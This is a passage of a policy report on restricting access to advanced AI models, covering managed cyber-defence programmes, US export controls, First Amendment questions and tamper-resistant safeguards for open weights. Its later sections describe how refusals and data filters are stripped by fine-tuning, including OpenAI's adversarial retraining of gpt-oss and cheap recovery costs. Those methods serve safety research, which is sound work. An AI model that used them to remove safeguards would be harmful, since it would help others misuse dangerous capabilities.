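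Anthropic could still shut the group out because the model was hosted. But the case casts doubt on the screening of partners, since the group got in through a supplier. Anthropic's current rules address part of the problem by requiring Red Team members to use devices that their organisation controls, run background checks and protect logins against phishing. Each extra partner still adds employees and suppliers who might let an outsider in.

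Theft of the weights would be worse, because no one could revoke the thief's access. Restricting access to a model also makes it a more attractive target. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore treat security as a condition of managed access and want the government to help protect the weights.

A model's size offers some protection against theft. A file as large as Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes two weeks, which gives staff more time to notice. A cap does nothing against an insider who carries out a disk, so the developer also has to limit who can access the file and record who does.

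The programmes create a list of unrepaired flaws, which is also worth stealing. An attacker with that list wouldn't need the model to find a way in. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want agreements with developers to cover protecting this data as well.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated on May 22 that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is some of the better evidence that the restricted model helped, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

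Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects as well. Most of the serious flaws it reported there were still unrepaired in May:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
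| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom asked it to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests show an unusually large jump in the model's hacking ability, but they mostly measured attacks, so they don't establish how much better it is at finding flaws in real software.

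Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, and maintainers had fixed 202 of them, or 0.8%. That percentage understates the repair rate because the total includes minor and unchecked findings that Anthropic had never reported to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 flaws that they had received and that had not been withdrawn. The ledger also seems to leave out most of what partners repaired in their own products. Even so, about 2,100 reported flaws still had no confirmed fix after Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, so the head start over open models was running out or had gone for those flaws.

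Companies that scan their own code fix flaws faster. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. OpenAI says human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanning tool as fixed since March. Unlike Anthropic's figures for open-source software, these totals don't separate trivial flaws from dangerous ones, but they suggest that a shortage of people to fix flaws holds defenders back more than a shortage of powerful models.

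A count of patches can't show that a programme worked, because the patches have to reach the machines that need them before attackers find the same flaws, and people using public models would have found some of those flaws anyway. A good evaluation would compare break-ins, repair times and costs at organisations with access and at similar ones without it, and would count any misuse by members. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison. If a developer can't admit all qualified applicants at once, it could admit them in random order and compare those admitted early with those still waiting. This would cost little, but serious break-ins are rare, so the first useful results would probably be about how quickly each group made repairs.

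## Can a government decide by law who may use a model?

Developers' access programmes are voluntary, so a government that disagrees with a company's choice of users needs legal power to change it. The United States has relied on export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian products that also have military uses.

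Export controls could apply to a model's weights, to remote use of the model on its developer's computers, or to the text it produces, and the law is different for each.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to control weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule mostly covered chips but also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

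A limit on training operations is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, even before anyone tests it. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. With more efficient methods, developers can build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit gradually misses models it was meant to cover.

The rule exempted published weights, no matter how capable the model was. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

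### Why publishing a model frees it from control

*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out an odd result of the Diffusion Rule. An American company would have needed a licence to send the weights of its best model to one hospital in Brazil, but not to post the same file online for everyone, including the Chinese army.

The exemption comes from a much older principle. Export law generally does not restrict published information, because restricting what anyone can already read is futile and hinders research. This makes sense for a journal article already in libraries, but less sense for weights that nobody outside the company has seen, because a government might want to review the decision to publish them.

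Congress could close the gap by treating the first upload of powerful weights as an export. A developer would then need either a licence or a way to keep foreigners from downloading the weights. Just Security objects that checking every customer would destroy the core of open access and probably stifle American innovation without doing much about foreign risks. The checks would not stop an approved American user from reposting the weights and would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

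The gap has mattered little so far because American companies have kept their most capable models closed. The government's first real attempt to control models involved two that were never published.

### The order of June 12, 2026

A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

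Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Fable 5 and use its hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

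The order on foreigners' access took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On June 26, after two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 the same day. Fable 5, the model the public had been using, stayed unavailable until the department withdrew the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access to both models returned on July 1.

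The episode showed that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. It is much less clear whether the law allowed the Commerce Department to do so.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

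The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly. A post on the Harvard Law Review blog observes that the regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to people from every country. A Canadian programmer, for example, needed a licence because of a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services. The letter also did not explain what a foreign intelligence service would use the models for. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide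 licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The first ground isn't tied to particular countries, but it applies to "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use a given item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified the item. Also, someone who uses Fable 5 through a website receives only its answers and learns nothing about how to build it.

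In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS itself had told companies that remote use was not an export, so foreigners could use software on an American server without a licence. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this applied only if the user could not download the software or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. The cloud industry relied on these opinions, and they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

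An agency can change its mind, but Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada who are Canadian, took the question to court on June 23. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not recover the ground it lost while the model was unavailable. Legion argued that no category of the export rules covers access to a model in the cloud, and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Such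 challenges are difficult because the Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging agency actions in court. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

A week after Legion sued, the government withdrew the order, which was the main thing Legion wanted a court to strike down. Without a ruling, nothing prevents the department from sending a similar letter to another company. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, still described export controls as a way to restrain AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A power that no court has tested may give officials considerable influence, since a company facing sudden closure has strong reasons to negotiate.

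### Was it the wrong tool?

Even people who want the government to be able to block dangerous models criticised the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a licensing system might be necessary but calls this decision arbitrary. Officials had not followed a formal testing process or set a threshold for what makes a model too dangerous, and they acted after customers had come to depend on the model. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. It warned that if one narrow flaw in a model's safeguards were generally enough to have it withdrawn, nearly all new releases would stop.

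Officials were using their existing powers, as Congress had not passed a licensing law for AI and the president's June 2 order had created only a voluntary review. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control that applies to every developer. Companies would then at least know in advance when they needed a licence.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the damage went further because foreign customers learned from the order not to depend on American AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order probably did help these companies market their models, but it can't be why the models existed, since building one takes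 far longer than a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models had reached about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, but this growth began long before June.

Their claim that the order locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models is also doubtful. It relies on figures for foreign-born staff, who make up as much as 70% at leading laboratories, but many immigrants are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. The order still excluded the rest, and losing part of the research staff for even two weeks seriously harms a company that uses its models to build the next ones.

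### When the answer itself is an export

Mayer Brown reads the June letter more narrowly, as expressing BIS's concern about what these two models could produce rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. Export law covers model outputs more clearly than it covers remote access. If a foreigner asks a model for the design of a missile guidance system and gets a usable one, the design is controlled information whether a person or a model wrote it, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

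The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could happen with models that anyone can use. It worked with an expert on the rules for military technology and asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably require a licence in at least one category. The testers used no tricks to get past the safeguards. But they did not build anything from the answers, so the results don't show that the information was accurate enough to use.

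Just Security argues that the exporter in such a case is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. The company can be liable for a civil penalty even if a user tricked the model. It may not be able to defend itself by saying the facts were already public, because a model may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and an answer to a single customer is not a publication.

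A company can hardly comply with these rules in full. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document requires a licence, but a model answers in seconds. The decision also depends on the user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. The same paragraph might be legal to send to a Canadian in Canada, require a licence for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Blocking every subject the rules cover would make the model much less useful to engineers and scientists.

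Just Security therefore recommends that regulators concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and consider whether foreign models already provide the same information. When someone abroad runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no American company to hold responsible for its answers, because the user already has everything needed to produce them.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

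BIS filed a new rule on remote access to chips, not models, on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Under the earlier opinions, Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent them legally in data centres abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the centre's customers are companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or if they are foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. Officials will decide applications case by case. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence.

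Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which reflects both a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading a large training run over several sites. But 760 H100s can run several copies of Kimi K3, so a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power abroad to use a frontier open model on a modest scale.

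The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if the supplier files reports. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the restriction on remote access, because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat.

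BIS avoided the legal problem of the June letter by applying the licence requirement to the chip. Sending a chip abroad is clearly an export, and regulators have long asked exporters what a buyer will do with a product. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old opinions considerably without overturning them. The rule leaves open whether a foreigner who only asks a hosted model a question is receiving an export.

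The rule also formally deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for AI weights. As of December 2026, the American control list therefore has no entry specifically for model weights, published or not. The department could still try to restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing model weights is speech, a federal law requiring a licence to publish powerful weights would face this objection.

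The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. The rules then treated encryption as an export that needed a license, and the State Department refused to grant one for either the program or the paper describing it. Lawfare recounts that Bernstein sued and won. The district court held that the program's source code was speech, like the paper, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

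A panel of the federal appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that encryption source code was speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech. It still upheld a ban on posting the program, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

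Programmers can read each other's source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a trillion weights. Researchers learn from published weights by running experiments on them with other software.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI models. The *Lawfare* article on Bernstein argues that weights are not protected speech. Another *Lawfare* article argues that language models are a form of pure speech because they model human expression. On that view, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A third, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a position between the two. It argues that ChatGPT's answers are hard to treat as ordinary communication between people, because no person at OpenAI is expressing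 an opinion when ChatGPT names the best Beatle. But it accepts that some laws on AI systems could be unconstitutional.

The reasoning in *Corley* seems the most useful guide. A law that required a licence because a model can break into computers would target something the model does. A court could accept that publishing the weights is partly speech and still uphold such a law under a less demanding standard than strict scrutiny. A court would be much less likely to uphold a law against publishing models that express certain political opinions.

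### What a licensing law would need

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing law should contain First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible because a law with these protections is more likely to be upheld if courts later decide that weights are speech, and the protections would limit arbitrary licensing decisions even if courts decide otherwise.

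In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but probably does not protect its weights. They still classify limits on open release or API access as an administrative prior restraint, so the procedure matters even to people who doubt that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that such a board must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the board must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. In other cases the Court has required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The appeals panel in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules lacked these protections.

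Clear standards for AI models would name the abilities that require a licence and the tests that detect them. Officials would have a deadline to test the model and either approve it or ask a judge to block it. The June order followed no such procedure. The department published no standards and did not go to court, leaving a customer to sue.

The deadline would be the hardest part to design. Nobody can withdraw published weights the way a cinema can stop showing a banned film, so approving a model by default because the testers ran out of time could be a serious mistake. But without a deadline, an official could block a model indefinitely by never deciding. A law could give testers several weeks, then require the government to ask a court for more time, with evidence of a specific danger. If the evidence were secret, a judge could examine it in private.

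### Where controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at chokepoints where someone who wants to use a model still depends on a person or company the law can reach.

Computing power is the most obvious point of control, because people still need chips to run the weights or train a successor. The remote access rule applies here, and can make large-scale use and further development more expensive for Chinese companies, including those that publish open models.

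A government can also restrict skilled help with open models. American export rules limit what citizens and companies may do for the military intelligence services of China and certain other countries, even when the work involves no controlled product. An American engineer who adapted an open model for such a service could break the law, even though anyone was free to download the model. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the new weights private, the exemption for published information would not cover those weights.

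All these measures work better against a company or a government than against a criminal. A bank thief can rent a few chips under a false name and needs no American engineer. The measures' effectiveness also depends on how much American technology a user needs. The United States can control a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China only through the chips that the company and its users need, and Chinese chips can already run some of the popular open models.

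## Can safeguards be built into a model that anyone can download?

Export controls can do little about a model that someone has already downloaded. A safeguard that stays with the downloaded copy has to be part of the weights. The usual one is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but people can remove it cheaply. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, making the model hard to retrain, or confining the knowledge to a part that the developer can delete before release.

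To find out how long a safeguard lasts, researchers play the attacker. They fine-tune the protected model on the subject it is meant to know little about, and count how many tokens of text it needs to catch up with an unprotected model. (For comparison, an average book contains a little over 100,000 tokens.)

### Leaving dangerous material out

Data filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. The team came mostly from AISI and the research group EleutherAI. They withheld material related to biological threats, such as research on potential pandemic viruses, then asked the models questions whose answers relate to bioweapons but are fairly harmless in themselves.

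A program searched every document for technical terms from a list and flagged documents containing two or more. The strictest version of the filter discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small language model, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

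On the harder version of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall. The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the withheld subjects, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning, such as a company might do on its own documents, did not restore the knowledge either.

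However, the general tests left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap heavily with the withheld material, so they did not measure the loss of knowledge that a vaccine researcher would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the prompt contained the summary of a biology paper, the filtered models could answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a text could also read it without the model, though a novice might still need help to understand it. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, did stop models from using the supplied text. But none of the safeguards the team tried worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

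### How cheaply can someone put the knowledge back?

Later studies found that filtering can remove more knowledge than the 2025 experiment suggested, but that undoing it takes very few resources. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect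 on larger models.

In October 2026, AISI researchers and others returned to the question in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026), which studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team left viral proteins out of the training data for some models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

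The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. This restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 in rented computing time, even for the largest model.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that one complete retraining run to undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip and cost roughly $50 at the rental price they assumed. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, since 300 million tokens is a lot of text to find, even though processing it takes little computing power.

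A filter's durability therefore depends mainly on how hard the missing text is to get. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting it to be an attacker's main obstacle, and noted that the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Real instructions for a weapon should be harder to assemble than a research dataset. But most protein data is already public, so this obstacle hardly exists for the models that Maiwald and colleagues tested. An attacker might also get some of the missing text by questioning an unfiltered open model.

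### Making a model hard to retrain

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive. One method, TAR, simulates the attack during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model for harm, measures how much the attack achieved, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt achieves less. In principle, this makes the finished model a poor starting point for an attacker.

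TAR and similar defences have not worked well in practice. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR because it is expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, damaged unrelated abilities and made the model's writing less fluent. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with TAR or other added defences. They were able to make every model comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities.

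Developers of these defences tend to overrate them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests was several hundred steps. Developers probably test a defence against the attacks it was designed to stop, but attackers can use other methods.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by starting earlier, combining filtering with active suppression while the model was still learning. They again used medicine as the stand-in and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

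The table gives their results for a model with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer, so a rise in biology loss is an unwanted side effect.

| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering documents | Rise in biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× | 0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 1.01 |
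| Unlearning (altering the finished model) | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | 20× | 0.59 |

Suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20 in this model, but only by three in one with 113 million parameters, so larger models may benefit more. It did little harm to general ability. The protection is still thin in absolute terms, because two million tokens of retraining is only about as much text as 15 to 20 books, or 0.01% of the model's original training data.

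These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one did. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, and a model can probably learn a subject's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts.

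### A part that the developer can leave out

Filtering withholds the knowledge from everyone, including people with a good reason to need it. A developer that wants to give vetted laboratories a fuller version has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. The American company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has tried to produce both versions in one training run, using a method called GRAM (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

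GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each risky subject. When the training text is about virology, the model uses its general weights and the virology module together to predict the next token. The module learns from this text every time, while in the main experiment the general weights learned from it only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in the one for vetted laboratories. With four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, the developer can make 16 versions of the same model.

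The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and withheld virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a subject's module left the model about as bad at that subject as one never trained on it, while its general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. When the researchers then fine-tuned it on about half a million tokens from each withheld subject, it resisted relearning them about as well as a model trained on filtered data. A model treated with an unlearning method recovered most of what it had supposedly lost. The pattern was the same in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

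GRAM did better than filtering when the training data was poorly labelled, as it usually is in practice. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. On the withheld subjects, the filtered models then performed like an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, and GRAM like one 60% of the way through. The difference is substantial, but a model 60% of the way through training still contains a good deal of knowledge about those subjects.

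Half a million tokens is also a light test, since O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text to recover part of the ability. In a post about the work, they say that larger models still do better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind ordinary models of their own size. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

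Most of the evidence for modular training comes from the people developing it. Other teams have worked with *Deep Ignorance* for longer. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a forerunner of GRAM, reports that the method took as many steps to undo as strict filtering but slightly reduced general knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for that reduction, the method took about as many steps to undo as the weaker of their two filters.

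In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic said it was very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models, but Dario Amodei mentioned this research there as a possible way to make them safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude product and isn't sure it ever will.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

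All of these methods depend on telling dangerous material from useful material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents. Much of the biology that matters for weapons is knowledge of this kind, and a model can write code, letters and legal summaries without it. Filtering seems not to work for tendencies such as rudeness. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour.

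Hacking, by contrast, requires skills that customers pay for. To break into a system, a model has to understand code, try something, work out why it failed and keep going. When Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on hacking tasks in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they found that most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Extra training on hacking exercises helped only slightly. A model that gets better at long tasks in general is therefore likely to get better at hacking, even if its developer has removed every text on the subject.

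GRAM's cybersecurity results don't show otherwise. The withheld material consisted of research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could attack a computer.

Some of the skill at building exploits seems to be separate from general ability. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had the same general score in August but differed widely at building exploits, so a developer may be able to leave out whatever training made the difference. But doing so would also make the model less useful to defenders. Hugging Face's team needed a model that could interpret real attack commands, and one trained without any information about attacks would have been useless to them.

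### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

If a developer expects its safeguards to fail, it can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which doesn't measure what the model can do after someone modifies it.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate what such an attacker might do, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

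According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the company's internal warning level. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly increase the biological ability available in open models.

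On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts' baseline. The altered model still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In biology it generally matched or slightly beat the best open models of the time (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3). It failed every hacking task in simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. On nearly every test in either field, it did no better than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below the High level.

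OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

The tests also suggest that mild filtering achieves very little compared with removing nearly all the material on a subject. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

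The assessment could not establish the worst case. The team had only small sets of specialised training material, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the steps of a real attack. The team also did not retrain the other open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was.

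Testers also can't anticipate before release which tools people will later attach to the model. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated 32-step attack, a kind of task that every model in the 2025 assessment had failed without hints. OpenAI can repeat its assessment with newer tools, but by then it is too late to withhold the model.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI for using its own framework without outside oversight and for comparing gpt-oss with the best open models, which keep improving. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, helped to run some of the tests, and the evaluation group METR gave feedback, but neither could have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues accept part of the second criticism, since many small increases in risk can add up. OpenAI still disclosed far more than its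 competitors. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable assessment.

### What a removable safeguard is worth

Once someone removes an open model's safeguards and shares the altered version, others can use it without repeating the work. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals have appeared, and that Hugging Face carries thousands of altered versions of open models.

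Refusals still stop some people. Someone who impulsively asks for help with a crime in an app that runs the original model may give up when it refuses. A more persistent person has to know that altered versions exist, find one that works, and trust a file from a stranger. For a very large model such as Kimi K3, they also need expensive hardware or a hosting company willing to run the altered version, and that company can add its own checks.

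The value of a safeguard that deters only some people depends on the harm. Fraud and harassment do more damage the more people attempt them, so a safeguard that deters half of would-be offenders prevents many crimes. One determined group could start a pandemic, so a safeguard that deters only casual users would do almost nothing to prevent one. Nobody has good figures for how many people a safeguard deters, and the 62% in Commey's calculations is an assumption.

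Refusals also hinder legitimate work, but less in an open model than in a closed one. A security team that finds an open model refuses too often can change it or download an altered version, while customers of a closed model have to apply for an exception and wait. An open model's refusals therefore work rather like a default setting that most people leave alone but a professional can change.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning a model for something harmless can do this, and that standard tests often miss the change. A company could adapt an open model for customer service and put it online without noticing that it now answers questions it used to refuse. Filtering the training data has a clear advantage here, because harmless fine-tuning doesn't teach the model what the developer left out.

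### What remains unsolved

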